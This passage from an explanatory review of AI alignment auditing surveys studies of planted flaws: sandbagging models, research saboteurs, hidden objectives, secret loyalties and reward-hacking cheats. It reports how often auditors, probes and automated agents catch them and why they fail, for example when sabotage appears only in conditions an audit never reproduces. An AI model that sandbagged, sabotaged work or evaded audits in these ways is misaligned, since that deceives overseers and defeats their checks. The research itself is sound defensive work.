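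Only one team lacked the training data, so the game can't separate the effect of the data from differences in the teams' skill. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from comparing the teams, and adds that real training data may not include a few documents that fully explain what is wrong. The game also had no false-alarm rate, because it included no model without a planted flaw and every team knew that something was wrong with the model.

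### Models that deliberately underperform

Companies test new models for dangerous abilities, but a model could defeat such a test by *sandbagging*, or deliberately performing below its ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether a blue team could detect sandbagging. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic.

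The red team prepared five language models. Cedar sandbagged on many kinds of task, and Oak only on hacking exercises. Both did better when given a secret password, which showed that they still had the ability. The other three models, Baobab, Maple and Yew, were clean controls. Baobab overused double negatives and Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning, but neither habit affected their scores. Oak also overused double negatives, so investigators could not tell from that habit alone whether a model was clean.

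The blue team had three or four members. They received the models, the test results and transcripts, and a smaller model that they knew to be honest. They did not know how the red team had trained the models, and the rules barred them from comparing the five with one another, because a real auditor may have only one new model to examine. To win, they had to give both sandbagging models a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% and each clean model at most 50%, and support each accusation with evidence that a referee found clear enough. They had 160 person-hours, followed by another 80 in which they could also train the models. The table shows the probability of sandbagging that they gave each model:

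| Model | Planted flaw | After 160 hours | After 80 more hours, with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | None | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | None | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | None | 95% | 95% |

Under the game's rules, the team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Tossing a coin would give 2.5 correct classifications on average. In its first report, the team was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

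Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its probabilities to meet the thresholds for winning, so the ranking of the models may be a fairer measure. In the first phase, the team gave the sandbagging model the higher probability in two of the six possible pairs of a sandbagging and a clean model, an AUROC of 0.33. In the second phase, it did so in three pairs and gave equal probabilities in one, for an AUROC of 0.58. With so few models, neither figure can be distinguished from chance.

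The strangest false alarm was Yew, a copy of the small model that the team knew to be honest, with extra layers that did nothing. The extra layers made Yew look like a larger model, so the team expected it to be more capable than the original and found its behaviour suspicious, for instance when it repeated commands that had already failed.

### Results by method

Taylor and colleagues assessed ten methods. They tried the three marked with an asterisk only after the game, when they already knew which models were sandbagging, so those results are weak evidence of what a blue team would have found.

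| Method | Sandbagging models | Clean models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts, by hand and with AI tools | Found nothing suspicious in Cedar, some odd failures in Oak | Frequent false alarms |
| Trying many prompts to raise scores | Raised Oak's hacking score by 8 points, helped Cedar little | Often raised scores as much or more |
| Making the model write the user's messages | No more confessions than from clean models | Results varied from model to model |
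| Probes for deception | Flagged Cedar on many tasks, missed Oak | False alarms on Baobab and Maple |
| Probes for sandbagging* | Flagged Cedar on some tasks, missed Oak | Not a clear improvement on deception probes |
| Adding random noise to the weights* | Small, inconsistent gains | Gains also occurred without sandbagging |
| Sparse autoencoders* | Some suspicious features in both | A suspicious feature also appeared in the unmodified original model |
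| Training on one correct answer from the same test | Restored full performance in both | Some gains, including 10 points for Baobab on science questions |
| Training on one correct answer from another test | Large gains in Cedar, almost none in Oak | The honest reference model also gained |
| Training the model not to refuse requests | No gains | No gains |

A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activations. The blue team trained its probes to tell honest statements from dishonest ones, and the probes gave Cedar clearly elevated scores on many tasks. This was the best evidence available in the first phase, but the team didn't trust it. Baobab's double negatives also raised the probes' scores, and the team couldn't correct for this. The probes also gave a false alarm on Maple because its scores were compared with too small a set of ordinary conversations. The false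 alarm disappeared when the researchers later used a larger set.

Training on a single correct answer was the most effective method. It raised Cedar's scores enough to move the team's probability from 25% to 96%. The team ran out of time before it could try this on the hacking exercises or on Yew. When the researchers did so after the game, Oak's hacking score rose by about 35 percentage points, which they believe would have convinced the team. But the password raised Oak's score by only 13 points, so much of the gain would have been ordinary improvement. The method causes false alarms because an honest model can also learn from the example.

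Restoring a model's full performance is therefore easier than proving that it was sandbagging. A company that only wants to know what its models can do could train each one on a correct answer and measure the result, without knowing which had been sandbagging. This works only for tests where someone can demonstrate a correct answer. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a model that sandbags in pursuit of its own goals might resist such training better than these models did.

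An earlier practice game shows how much the false-alarm rate depends on the clean controls. Like the main game, it had two sandbagging and three clean models, but the red team made only a minimal effort and gave the clean models no odd habits. In 40 person-hours, the blue team caught one of the sandbagging models, became moderately suspicious of the other and raised no false alarms. In the first phase of the main game, it wrongly accused all three clean models.

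### Overt saboteurs and evidence lost in summaries

Anthropic audits its models before release, partly to check that they won't sabotage the company's research. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested a lighter version of this audit on five variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had trained three of them to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but not to evade an audit. The other two were clean controls.

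An automated agent first ran the models through simulated tasks, with the same settings as in a real audit. It generated about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 instructions, scored them and wrote a report on each model. Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to study the results. He classified all five models correctly, assigning each saboteur a probability above 97% of being one and each clean model a probability below 50%. Someone guessing at random would get all five right about 3% of the time.

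The automated agent alone would have caught one of the three saboteurs. In its scores and summaries for individual transcripts, it almost always flagged sabotage when it occurred. But for the two models trained on subtler sabotage, it omitted these incidents from its overall report, and the average scores were no worse than the clean models'. Bowman caught these two by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

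An average can hide such evidence. Suppose that 21 of 2,100 transcripts contain blatant sabotage and score 10 for misbehaviour, while the others score 2 on average. The model's average is then 2.08, compared with 2.00 for a model that never sabotages anything. Few people would notice this difference, but anyone who read the 21 highest-scoring transcripts would find every incident. A written summary can lose the same evidence if it describes what is typical of thousands of transcripts.

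All five models also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released Sonnet 4.5, in ways unrelated to sabotage. Treutlein and colleagues point out that the agent could have caught all three saboteurs unaided if the clean controls had behaved as well as the released model. But comparing the five with the released model would not have separated the saboteurs from the two clean models, which also scored clearly higher for misbehavior than the released model.

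Reading the worst transcripts exposes a saboteur only if some of them are incriminating on their own. If every action could pass for an honest mistake, an auditor would have to compare the saboteur's average performance with what it should be able to achieve. Treutlein and colleagues have not seen their automated agents make this comparison effectively.

### A saboteur that the audit missed

Anthropic describes a later, harder test in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview. The red team trained a model to put bugs into code only under conditions of use that the audit did not reproduce, and the audit failed to detect this behavior. However, the system that monitors models in use detected the bugs, and the tools that check training data flagged the data used to create the model.

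In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi takes this as confirmation that a misaligned model could pass all the evaluations with a fairly simple strategy, provided that nobody noticed it learning the strategy in training. The test supports the claim that such a model could pass the audit, but it is less clear whether anyone would notice during training. The tools flagged data that openly taught the bad behaviour, but Anthropic acknowledges that a model could also learn bad behaviour from data in which each example looks harmless.

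Anthropic adds that its audits succeeded in all its earlier exercises of this kind, but that record is weaker evidence than it sounds. The game with the hidden objective was the only one in which the red team had worked extensively to make the flaw hard to discover. In another exercise, a brief human review found highly concerning deception in all four misaligned models, but it also found concerning behaviour, though less of it, in the four comparison models. In a third, an automated auditor missed 3 of 10 planted behaviours.

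### Sabotaged research projects

An auditor can also examine a model's work instead of the model. AI companies increasingly use models for safety research, and a misaligned model could corrupt the results. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tested whether auditors would notice such sabotage. A human expert played the part of the misaligned model.

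The expert carried out ten new research projects honestly, then repeated nine of them, three of them twice, with the aim of reaching a wrong main conclusion. The resulting 12 sabotaged records contained 33 separate flaws. The researchers classed 17 as major, meaning that the correct conclusion depended on fixing them, and 16 as minor.

Twenty-five auditors carried out 104 audits, each of a single record. They could read the record's final report, code, results and log of file changes and commands. They also had two AI-written audits of the record, and could use other AI tools and run experiments with unlimited computing power. They knew that about half of the records were sabotaged. After 90 minutes of active work on a record, they estimated the probability that it was sabotaged and made up to five guesses at the flaws.

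The AUROC was 0.59, with a 95% interval from 0.37 to 0.77, so the auditors may have done no better than chance. It had been 0.51 after 30 minutes, but the data are too few to show that the extra hour helped. The table shows what would happen if a company acted on the auditors' probabilities at different thresholds:

| Flag a record if the probability is at least | Audits of sabotaged records flagged | Audits of honest records flagged |
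|---|---|---|
| 30% | 82% | 73% |
| 50% | 55% | 35% |
| 54% | 51% | 31% |

If sabotage were rare, almost all flags would be false alarms. Shenoy and colleagues calculate what would happen with the 50% threshold if 1% of records were sabotaged. In 10,000 audits, auditors would flag about 55 of the 100 sabotaged records and about 3,430 of the 9,900 honest ones, so only about 1.6% of the flags would be correct. The calculation assumes that auditors would still flag the same share of each kind of record, but auditors who expect sabotage in one record out of 100 would probably flag fewer of both kinds, as inspectors do when flaws are rare.

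Honest research also contains mistakes, which helps explain the false alarms. An auditor who finds a bug or a poor choice of method in an honest record has found a native flaw, but still has to judge whether it was deliberate.

One person did all the sabotage and already knew the honest result of each project, an advantage a real saboteur might not have. When researchers tried to predict the main findings of six of the projects beforehand, they were fully right only about 40% of the time. On the other hand, auditors learned the truth after each audit, so those who did several could get to know the saboteur's habits.

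### Language models as auditors

Shenoy and colleagues also gave the records to nine language models, which wrote two reports on each. Unlike the human auditors, the models had no AI-written audits to consult, could not run experiments and received no feedback. The table compares the people with two of the strongest models. The third column counts only flaws that an auditor identified completely. The last two columns give half credit for a partial identification, and the final column also uses the best answer from all reports on the same record.

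| Auditor | AUROC | Fully identified | With half credit | Best of all reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with AI help | 0.59 | 17.4% | 21.9% | 47.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.74 | 25.8% | 32.6% | 42.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.73 | 31.8% | 37.1% | 45.5% |

The models probably identified flaws better than a single person did, but the 95% intervals for the differences include zero, and the evidence is weaker for AUROC. The people also used older AI tools, because the rules allowed only models released by 1 June 2026.

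Additional reports helped because different auditors found different flaws. Two reports from Fable 5.1 did about as well as three to six from people. However, the last column assumes that somebody could pick the correct diagnoses out of the wrong ones. Even with every human and AI report combined, 13 of the 33 flaws, including five major ones, were not completely identified.

### Flagging a model and identifying its flaw

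An auditor can flag a model or a project as suspicious without knowing what is wrong with it. A flag may be enough to delay a release, but fixing the problem requires identifying the flaw. Success rates on the two tasks can differ widely. At the 50% threshold, auditors in the sabotage study flagged 55% of the sabotaged records they examined, but they fully identified only 17% of the flaws in them. They partly identified another 9% and missed 74%. For 16 of the 33 flaws, no auditor made even a partial identification.

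A correct flag may also rest on the wrong evidence. In the first phase of the sandbagging game, the blue team classified only one model correctly: Oak, which it gave a 93% probability of sandbagging. But the team put the probability at 92% for a set of reasoning problems, where Oak was not sandbagging, and at only 75% for the hacking exercises, where it was. Scoring only the overall verdict would count this as a success.

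Conversely, one auditor correctly identified the major flaw in a sabotaged project but still thought the project was more likely to be honest than sabotaged. A correct diagnosis received full credit regardless of the auditor's confidence in it, and auditors often listed wrong explanations alongside the right one. The 17% may therefore overstate how often an audit would lead to the right repair.

Auditors could find one major flaw and still miss others. In a project with six planted flaws, three of them major, four of the five auditors fully identified the same major flaw and the fifth partly identified it. None of them found either of the other two major flaws. An organisation that fixed the flaw they found and then trusted the project would still have had a misleading result.

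### What made flaws easy or hard to find

Auditors did best when the material they could examine contained direct evidence of the flaw. Documents described the hidden objective, and transcripts showed the overt saboteurs destroying things. In the six-flaw project, the flaw that nearly everyone found was a training setting that was much too low. The saboteur had accidentally revealed it by running a late comparison in which a higher setting worked better.

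Flaws of omission may be harder to notice. In two sabotaged records from another project, the major flaw was that the researcher had never tried the method that worked. One of four auditors identified it in the first record and one of three in the second.

A flaw that affects more of a model's behaviour gives auditors more chances to detect it. Probes detected Cedar's widespread sandbagging, as did training on a different test. Neither method detected Oak's sandbagging, which was limited to one kind of task. The audit in Anthropic's later test missed the saboteur because it never produced the conditions under which the saboteur misbehaved.

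Some methods depend on the model having learned a description of its own flaw. The model with the hidden objective avoided a subject in its own answers but raised it when made to write the user's side of a conversation. A related method would have exposed one of the overt saboteurs. When the researchers gave it the opening words "The next time I'm deployed", it continued with a plan to sabotage Anthropic. Such methods revealed nothing in the sandbagging game. Taylor and colleagues suggest that their models may have learned to underperform as a reflex, without any concept of themselves as sandbagging.

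A saboteur who can choose when to act will be harder to catch than one who must sabotage every project. After each sabotaged project, the expert in the study by Shenoy and colleagues rated how easy the flaws would be to find, and these ratings correlated moderately (0.53) with the human auditors' results. Neither the human nor the AI auditors even partly identified any flaw in the attacks the expert rated hardest to catch. The human auditors were still somewhat suspicious of these projects, with an AUROC of 0.75, but that figure comes from only two distinct attacks.

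## Automated auditors and suites of models with planted behaviours

Games with human investigators produce few results. Nobody can investigate a model afresh after learning what is wrong with it, so the hidden-objective game gave only four trials, one per team, all on the same flaw. Anthropic also says that auditors vary in skill and that recruiting enough experts for statistically meaningful results is nearly impossible. An AI agent can play the same game hundreds of times, because each new copy starts with no memory of earlier games. Researchers can also give the agent one more tool and measure how much more often it succeeds. But repeating a game on one model only makes the detection rate for one flaw more precise, so researchers also need many models with different flaws.

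### Three automated auditors

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three agents. One, the investigator, played the hidden-objective game using chat, a search of the training data and tools for examining the model's internal activity. It won 13% of the time and often fixated on its first hypotheses. When many copies investigated in parallel and the system combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. If the copies succeeded or failed independently, four would be enough for a 43% chance that at least one was right. Since Anthropic ran many, the copies probably tended to make the same mistakes, or combining their findings sometimes lost the correct answer.

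An evaluation agent had an easier task, because researchers told it which behaviour to look for. It wrote a test for that behaviour, and in 88% of runs the test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The failures were concentrated in a few subtle or rare behaviours.

Anthropic developed a red-teaming agent for its assessment of Claude 4. The agent holds hundreds of conversations with a model to look for concerning behaviour. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, so the exact 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is 35% to 93%. A person has to review the many possibly concerning transcripts it produces, so the detection rate of the whole audit also depends on that person.

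Anthropic used the hidden-objective game both to develop the investigator and to test it, so the 13% and 42% may be too high for other models. Anthropic also warns that the agents sometimes fail in ways people would not, such as losing track of a long investigation. A tool that helps an agent may therefore not help a person.

### How AuditBench plants its flaws

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) presents a suite of 56 models with 14 planted behaviours. All are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, trained to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in many conversations. Others are rare. For example, one behaviour is to hide messages about AI welfare in text, but only when the context suggests that the model is generating training data.

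The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. In *transcript distillation*, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. In *synthetic document fine-tuning*, they trained it on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour.

Many of these models would admit to the behaviour when asked. In a post on the first version of the suite, Sheshadri and colleagues report that models trained on documents confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts, and models trained on transcripts to about 9%. To prevent this, an automated system provoked confessions and rewrote them to remove the admission. Some models were then trained to imitate the rewritten replies. Others were trained with *Kahneman-Tversky Optimization* (KTO), which also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid, and reduced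 the rates to about 2% and 1%. Combining fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of preventing confessions gives 56 models.

The process also introduced a flaw by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 transcripts of early investigations and found that in 20% of them the model continued past its own answer and invented the user's reply. Almost all of these models had been trained with KTO, and about 11% of the KTO examples contained a user's message where the assistant's answer should have been. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated every experiment. In the worst-affected model, the share of replies flagged for this error fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining flags were false alarms.

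### How often the agent succeeds

The investigator in AuditBench is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It questions the target until it has generated 25,000 tokens (short pieces of text), then narrows its findings to at most ten guesses about the planted behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judges whether any guess is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

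Every version of the agent can chat with the target. Three of the extra tools prompt the target in unusual ways. One makes it continue raw text, one makes it write the user's next message, and one (*prefilling*) supplies the opening words of its answer. The agent can write these prompts itself, or a helper model can write up to 100 at a time and return all the results.

Another tool is Petri, an open-source program in which an AI agent tests a model in many simulated scenarios. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) reports that it elicited deception and other misaligned behaviour when applied to 14 leading models. In AuditBench, the investigator received summaries of the 50 Petri conversations that looked most concerning or bizarre. The table gives success rates across all 56 models:

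| Tools available | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with helper | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, with helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with helper | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three, without helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Altering internal activity to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

The best tool, continuing raw text, succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models trained on documents, but its overall average implies a success rate of only about 31% across the two groups trained on transcripts. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group (trained on documents, without KTO) and 22.2% on the hardest (trained on transcripts, with KTO). On the hardest group, 9 of the 12 extra tools made the agent less successful than chat alone, and none improved its success rate by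 more than 2.1 percentage points.

Each figure in the table comes from 896 runs, but these cover only 14 behaviours, and success varies widely between them. With ordinary chat, the agent identified a model's excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. The margin of error would be about 3 points if the runs were independent. If the success rates for the 14 behaviours had a standard deviation of 35 points, the margin for a new set of similar behaviours would be about 18 points (1.96 × 35/√14). Comparisons between tools are more reliable because every tool was tested on the same models.

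### A model that favours Anthropic's researchers

The right tool can expose a flaw that ordinary questions miss, as with the AuditBench behaviour *Contextual Optimism*. The model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. An auditor who never mentions Anthropic sees nothing unusual, and the agent rarely found this behaviour with chat alone. None of the tools that examine or alter the model's internal activity helped.

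When the helper had the target write users' messages, some of the invented users introduced themselves as Anthropic researchers, as users in the training data had. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies and noticed the favouritism. With this tool, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the model trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the one trained on transcripts, neither of which was trained with KTO.

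### Why useful evidence may not help the agent

A tool can produce good evidence without improving the agent's success rate. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap*. They also tested the tools without the agent, to assess their evidence separately. In one of these tests, a model that knew the planted behaviour judged whether each piece of a tool's output would help an auditor find it.

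In two-thirds of the runs where the agent could make the target continue raw text but had to write the prompts itself, it never used this tool. It also used prefilling poorly, supplying opening words that the target would probably have written anyway. The helper models solved much of this problem by automatically trying many different prompts.

Other tools distracted the agent. When it read Petri's summaries, it questioned the target about a third as often as it did with chat alone, and half of these runs tested ideas taken from Petri, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself. With Petri, it identified the tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but the concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. Petri's standard scenarios mostly involve opportunities for serious sabotage, which few AuditBench models were trained to exploit, so its low score may reflect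 the choice of scenarios. Altering a model's internal activity to encourage honesty often made it confess to faults it did not have.

The agent could also see the right evidence and draw the wrong conclusion. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that works only for the test cases. A *sparse autoencoder*, the tool that helped one of the human teams, found features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding but did not check for cheating.

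The size of the gap depends on the agent as well as the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help from the surrounding software, and Haiku 4.5 is far from the strongest model available. A company that uses a different agent therefore needs to measure that agent's success rate.

### What the success rate leaves out

AuditBench includes no clean models, so it cannot measure a false-alarm rate. The agent is told that the target has a planted quirk and encouraged to finish with close to ten candidates if the evidence supports that many. It might list several quirks for a clean model too. Anthropic's test with overt saboteurs did include clean models.

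Allowing ten guesses also makes success much easier than requiring one verdict, since a run succeeds if any guess is right and wrong guesses are not penalised. Someone who had read the list of 14 behaviours could submit the same ten for every model and succeed on 40 of the 56 (71%) without examining any of them. The agent does not receive this list, but it is public and may end up in the training data of future models. A high score could then reflect knowledge of the benchmark, as with the LAVA-M bugs.

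Some of the guesses marked wrong may describe real flaws that Llama had before any were planted. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove these, so an agent can correctly report one and receive no credit.

An audit may also miss a behaviour because the planting did not work well. All 56 Llama models showed their planted behaviour more than the original Llama did, but *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applied a stricter test to 13 AuditBench models based on the smaller Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than the original Qwen. Only seven passed. The study's own auditing method worked on all seven, but with so few models, its true miss rate could be as high as 35% (one-sided 95% bound).

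### Comparing a model with its earlier version

An auditor who has the model from before its latest training can compare the two versions to look for what changed, which researchers call *model diffing*. A company auditing its own model usually has this earlier version.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the two versions' scores for each possible next token. If *ℓ* is the score that a version gives token *v* after a piece of text *x*, the difference is

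$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{new}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{old}}(x)$$

The method calculates this at many points in ordinary web pages and counts how often each token is among those whose scores rose most. Suppose training on cake recipes raises the score of "cake" from 1 to 3 in a sentence about the weather, where the most likely word scores 12. The model will almost never write "cake" there, but if the same rise occurs in thousands of other sentences, "cake" will have one of the highest counts.

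An investigating agent did better with this list than without it, even when the researchers had diluted the training data with twice as much unrelated text. On models with many planted biases, a single pass found tokens related to about a third of the biases. These tokens help an auditor decide where to look, but the auditor still has to work out what each bias is.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* compares the two versions' weights instead and keeps only the strongest pattern in the changes. On AuditBench, this greatly improved results for models trained on documents but did little for those trained on transcripts. A second method, which compares outputs, performed about as well. It also worked when a model instructed to behave safely replaced the earlier version as the reference.

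These results are hard to compare. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that researchers tested each earlier method on a different set of models with planted behaviours and used a different measure of success. It proposes a common score for comparing methods but says the score is not a detector. Harmless training also changes a model, so a detector would need a false-alarm rate measured on models with only harmless changes.

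### Training a model to report its own behaviour

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of a model. They then trained an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights, that makes each copy describe its own behaviour when asked. An auditor can attach the same adapter to a new model built from the same original and ask what that model has learned.

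On an earlier version of AuditBench, an agent with this tool succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. The adapter produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models, but an auditor would still have to pick it out from the incorrect ones. On a copy of the model from the hidden-objective game, the adapter revealed 16 of the 52 behaviours, compared with 2 for the unaided model. The adapter never revealed the underlying goal of getting high scores from reward models.

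The adapter reported some kind of sandbagging in 33.0% of its responses on the two sandbagging models that the human blue team had failed to detect, and in 15.8% on AuditBench models, which have other flaws. The second figure is close to a false-alarm rate. A single report of sandbagging is weak evidence, because it is only about twice as likely from a model that sandbags as from one with a different flaw. The adapter also did not identify which tasks the two models were sandbagging on.

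### Secret loyalties

Auditors do much worse when a behaviour appears only in narrow circumstances that they have no reason to try. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to favour a particular politician under specific conditions. They tried five ways of prompting the models to reveal this and collected 30 responses for each combination of model, method and level of prior knowledge.

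Auditors who knew only that a model might have a hidden objective or a secret loyalty detected nothing. The detection rate was still 0% for every model and method when they were also told the conditions under which the loyalty appeared, but not which politician it favoured. When they were told the politician's name, the rate ranged from 0% to 17%. Auditors raised no false alarms about models that had never learned the loyalty, however much they were told.

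Zero detections in 30 responses gives an upper bound of 9.5% on the detection rate for one method and model. The 30 responses came from ten prompts, each used three times, so if responses to the same prompt tend to agree, the bound could be as high as 26%. These rates are shares of individual responses, whereas AuditBench counts whole investigations. At a rate of 17%, an auditor who read all 30 responses would have found five that revealed the loyalty.

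Lamerton and Roger also ran Petri 20 times on each model at each level of knowledge. Petri's scores for models with the loyalty stayed close to those for untrained models until its instructions included both the politician's name and the conditions. The loyalty then appeared in 40% to 50% of audits of the three main trained models. But the smallest untrained model also gave responses that looked loyal in 70% of its audits, compared with 40% for the trained model of the same size.

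## Whether results on planted models carry over to real ones

Developers want to know how well an audit would detect flaws that nobody planted, and the detection rates in the last two sections can overestimate or underestimate this. Training a flaw into a model may leave traces that an unplanted flaw would not, which makes the measured rate too high. It may also damage the model in ways that interfere with the auditor's tools, which can make the rate too low. Both errors can occur in the same model, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

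### Traces left by the training

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for such traces in 33 model organisms. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned to give harmful advice, and six had learned to keep a word secret in a guessing game. One had come to love cats after training on lists of numbers. The researchers ran each model and its original version on 10,000 pieces of ordinary text and compared their activations halfway through the network. They averaged the difference separately for each of the first five tokens:

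$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{new}}_{ij} - h^{\text{old}}_{ij}\right)$$

Here *h* is the list of activations at token *j* of text *i*, and *N* is 10,000.

The texts were unrelated to the planted subjects, but the average difference still revealed those subjects. The researchers could translate it into words such as "stocks" and "options". They could also add it to the model's activations as it wrote, which is called *steering*. When they steered a model trained on risky financial advice and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks.

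An AI agent that received these results and could ask the model five questions identified at least the broad subject of the training for 30 of the 33 models (91%). The best agent without the results did so for 39%, although it could ask 50 questions. Both agents knew that the model had received extra training, so these figures don't measure how well they could tell a flawed model from a clean one.

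The traces seem to arise because the training is narrow. If every training document is about cakes, a model can predict them better by making cake-related words more likely in any context. When Minder and colleagues removed the average difference from the activations, all three models they tested got worse at predicting their training documents, and two got better at predicting unrelated text. Broad training, such as the training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant, left little or no trace. A native flaw that arose during broad training would therefore probably be harder to find by this method.

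One remedy is to dilute the training documents with unrelated text. When the two were mixed in equal amounts, no agent's average grade was higher than the grade for naming the broad subject. But one of the three models tested also learned the false facts less well, so dilution weakened the planted flaw in that model as well as the trace it left.

A trace can also appear in what a model writes, and an auditor can find it there without comparing the model to an earlier version. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* examined 18,584 responses from AuditBench models that had learned their behaviours from documents about the fictional assistant PRISM-4. The instructions never mentioned PRISM-4, but 15.2% of the responses referred to it or its fictional maker. In a sample of 300 of these, 41% were unrelated to the prompt, and about half of that group described the model's hidden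 behaviour as a documented fact. That is about 3% of all responses. If the leaks were spread evenly across models, an auditor who read 100 responses would have a 96% chance of finding at least one such description.

In a comment on the post, a group of independent researchers reports that a tool for finding such leaks raised an auditor's detection rate on AuditBench to 73%, higher than with any other tool tested so far. They had not yet published this result. They also warn that future deceptive models would not leak their training data like this, so the tool's success on AuditBench may be misleading.

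### The same flaw planted in seven ways

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the method of planting a flaw matters when the flaw stays the same. It used three harmless quirks: believing eight false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in any military discussion.

Six of the researchers' seven methods add a separate round of training to a finished model. This training uses example conversations, synthetic documents or *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), in which the model is trained on pairs of answers to favour the one with the quirk. Each type of training was used both with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. For the seventh, *integrated* method, the researchers altered some of the data from one stage of the model's original training and repeated that stage, which was possible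 because the developers of the model, OLMo 2, had published its training data. Including repeats and versions based on a second small model, Gemma 3, they trained 61 models.

A model that shows its quirk more often is easier to detect, so the researchers adjusted the training until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often on the relevant subject. Nearly all were within six percentage points of the integrated version. On other subjects, the quirk appeared in 0.14% of responses on average. The researchers also excluded the submarine models trained on documents, because some of these revealed the quirk in ordinary answers.

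They then tried four tools that use a model's internal activity. Two were steering and the *logit lens*, which translates activations directly into words. A third, the *Jacobian lens*, is a refinement of the logit lens. The fourth was an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The researchers also made 96 more models by *distillation*, in which a different base model learns from conversations written by a model that already has the quirk. The table gives average results for the oracle:

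| How the model acquired its quirk | Quirk correctly identified |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training, integrated method only | 10.8% |
| Distillation from models trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Distillation from models trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distillation from models trained with DPO | 5.6% |

The oracle's detection rate on the directly trained models suggests that it would catch 41% of native flaws. If native flaws resembled those planted by the integrated method, it would catch only about a quarter that many.

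For the cake quirk, at least, chance differences between training runs don't explain these gaps, because repeating the training with the data in a different order changed the results very little. But no simple rule predicts which models' quirks will be easy to find. The ranking of the methods changed from one quirk to another and sometimes from one base model to another. Replacing the submarine training data with synthetic data made the quirk harder to find, even though the models showed it just as often. In eight comparisons, dilution substantially lowered the oracle's success in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

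Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the unnatural style of the usual training data may reveal a quirk. A distilled model doesn't pick up this style because it learns from ordinary-sounding answers. Their models had only about a billion parameters and the quirks were harmless, so the gaps may differ in size for a large model with a dangerous flaw. The oracle also had the advantage of comparing each model with an earlier version.

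Like near-identical copies of one flaw, different flaws planted by the same method may share a trace and so count as fewer independent trials.

### Damage to the rest of the model

Arcadia Alignment is mainly concerned that planting a flaw harms the rest of the model. Most of the model organisms it tested did well on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but none came close to its original version on every measure. Almost all became less consistent in their preferences. One AuditBench model, based on a version of Qwen that reasons before it answers, used this reasoning properly only 56% of the time, down from 100%.

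Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. One of AuditBench's developers replied that the team had deliberately trained the Qwen models without reasoning and obtained its main results with Llama models. Another commenter pointed out that MMLU scores fell only slightly and that a model trained to be poetic or flattering can be expected to follow instructions less exactly. This commenter agreed, however, that the planted behaviours are more conspicuous than they should be for testing audits. Damage to the model distorts a detection rate only if it changes what the auditor's tools can find.

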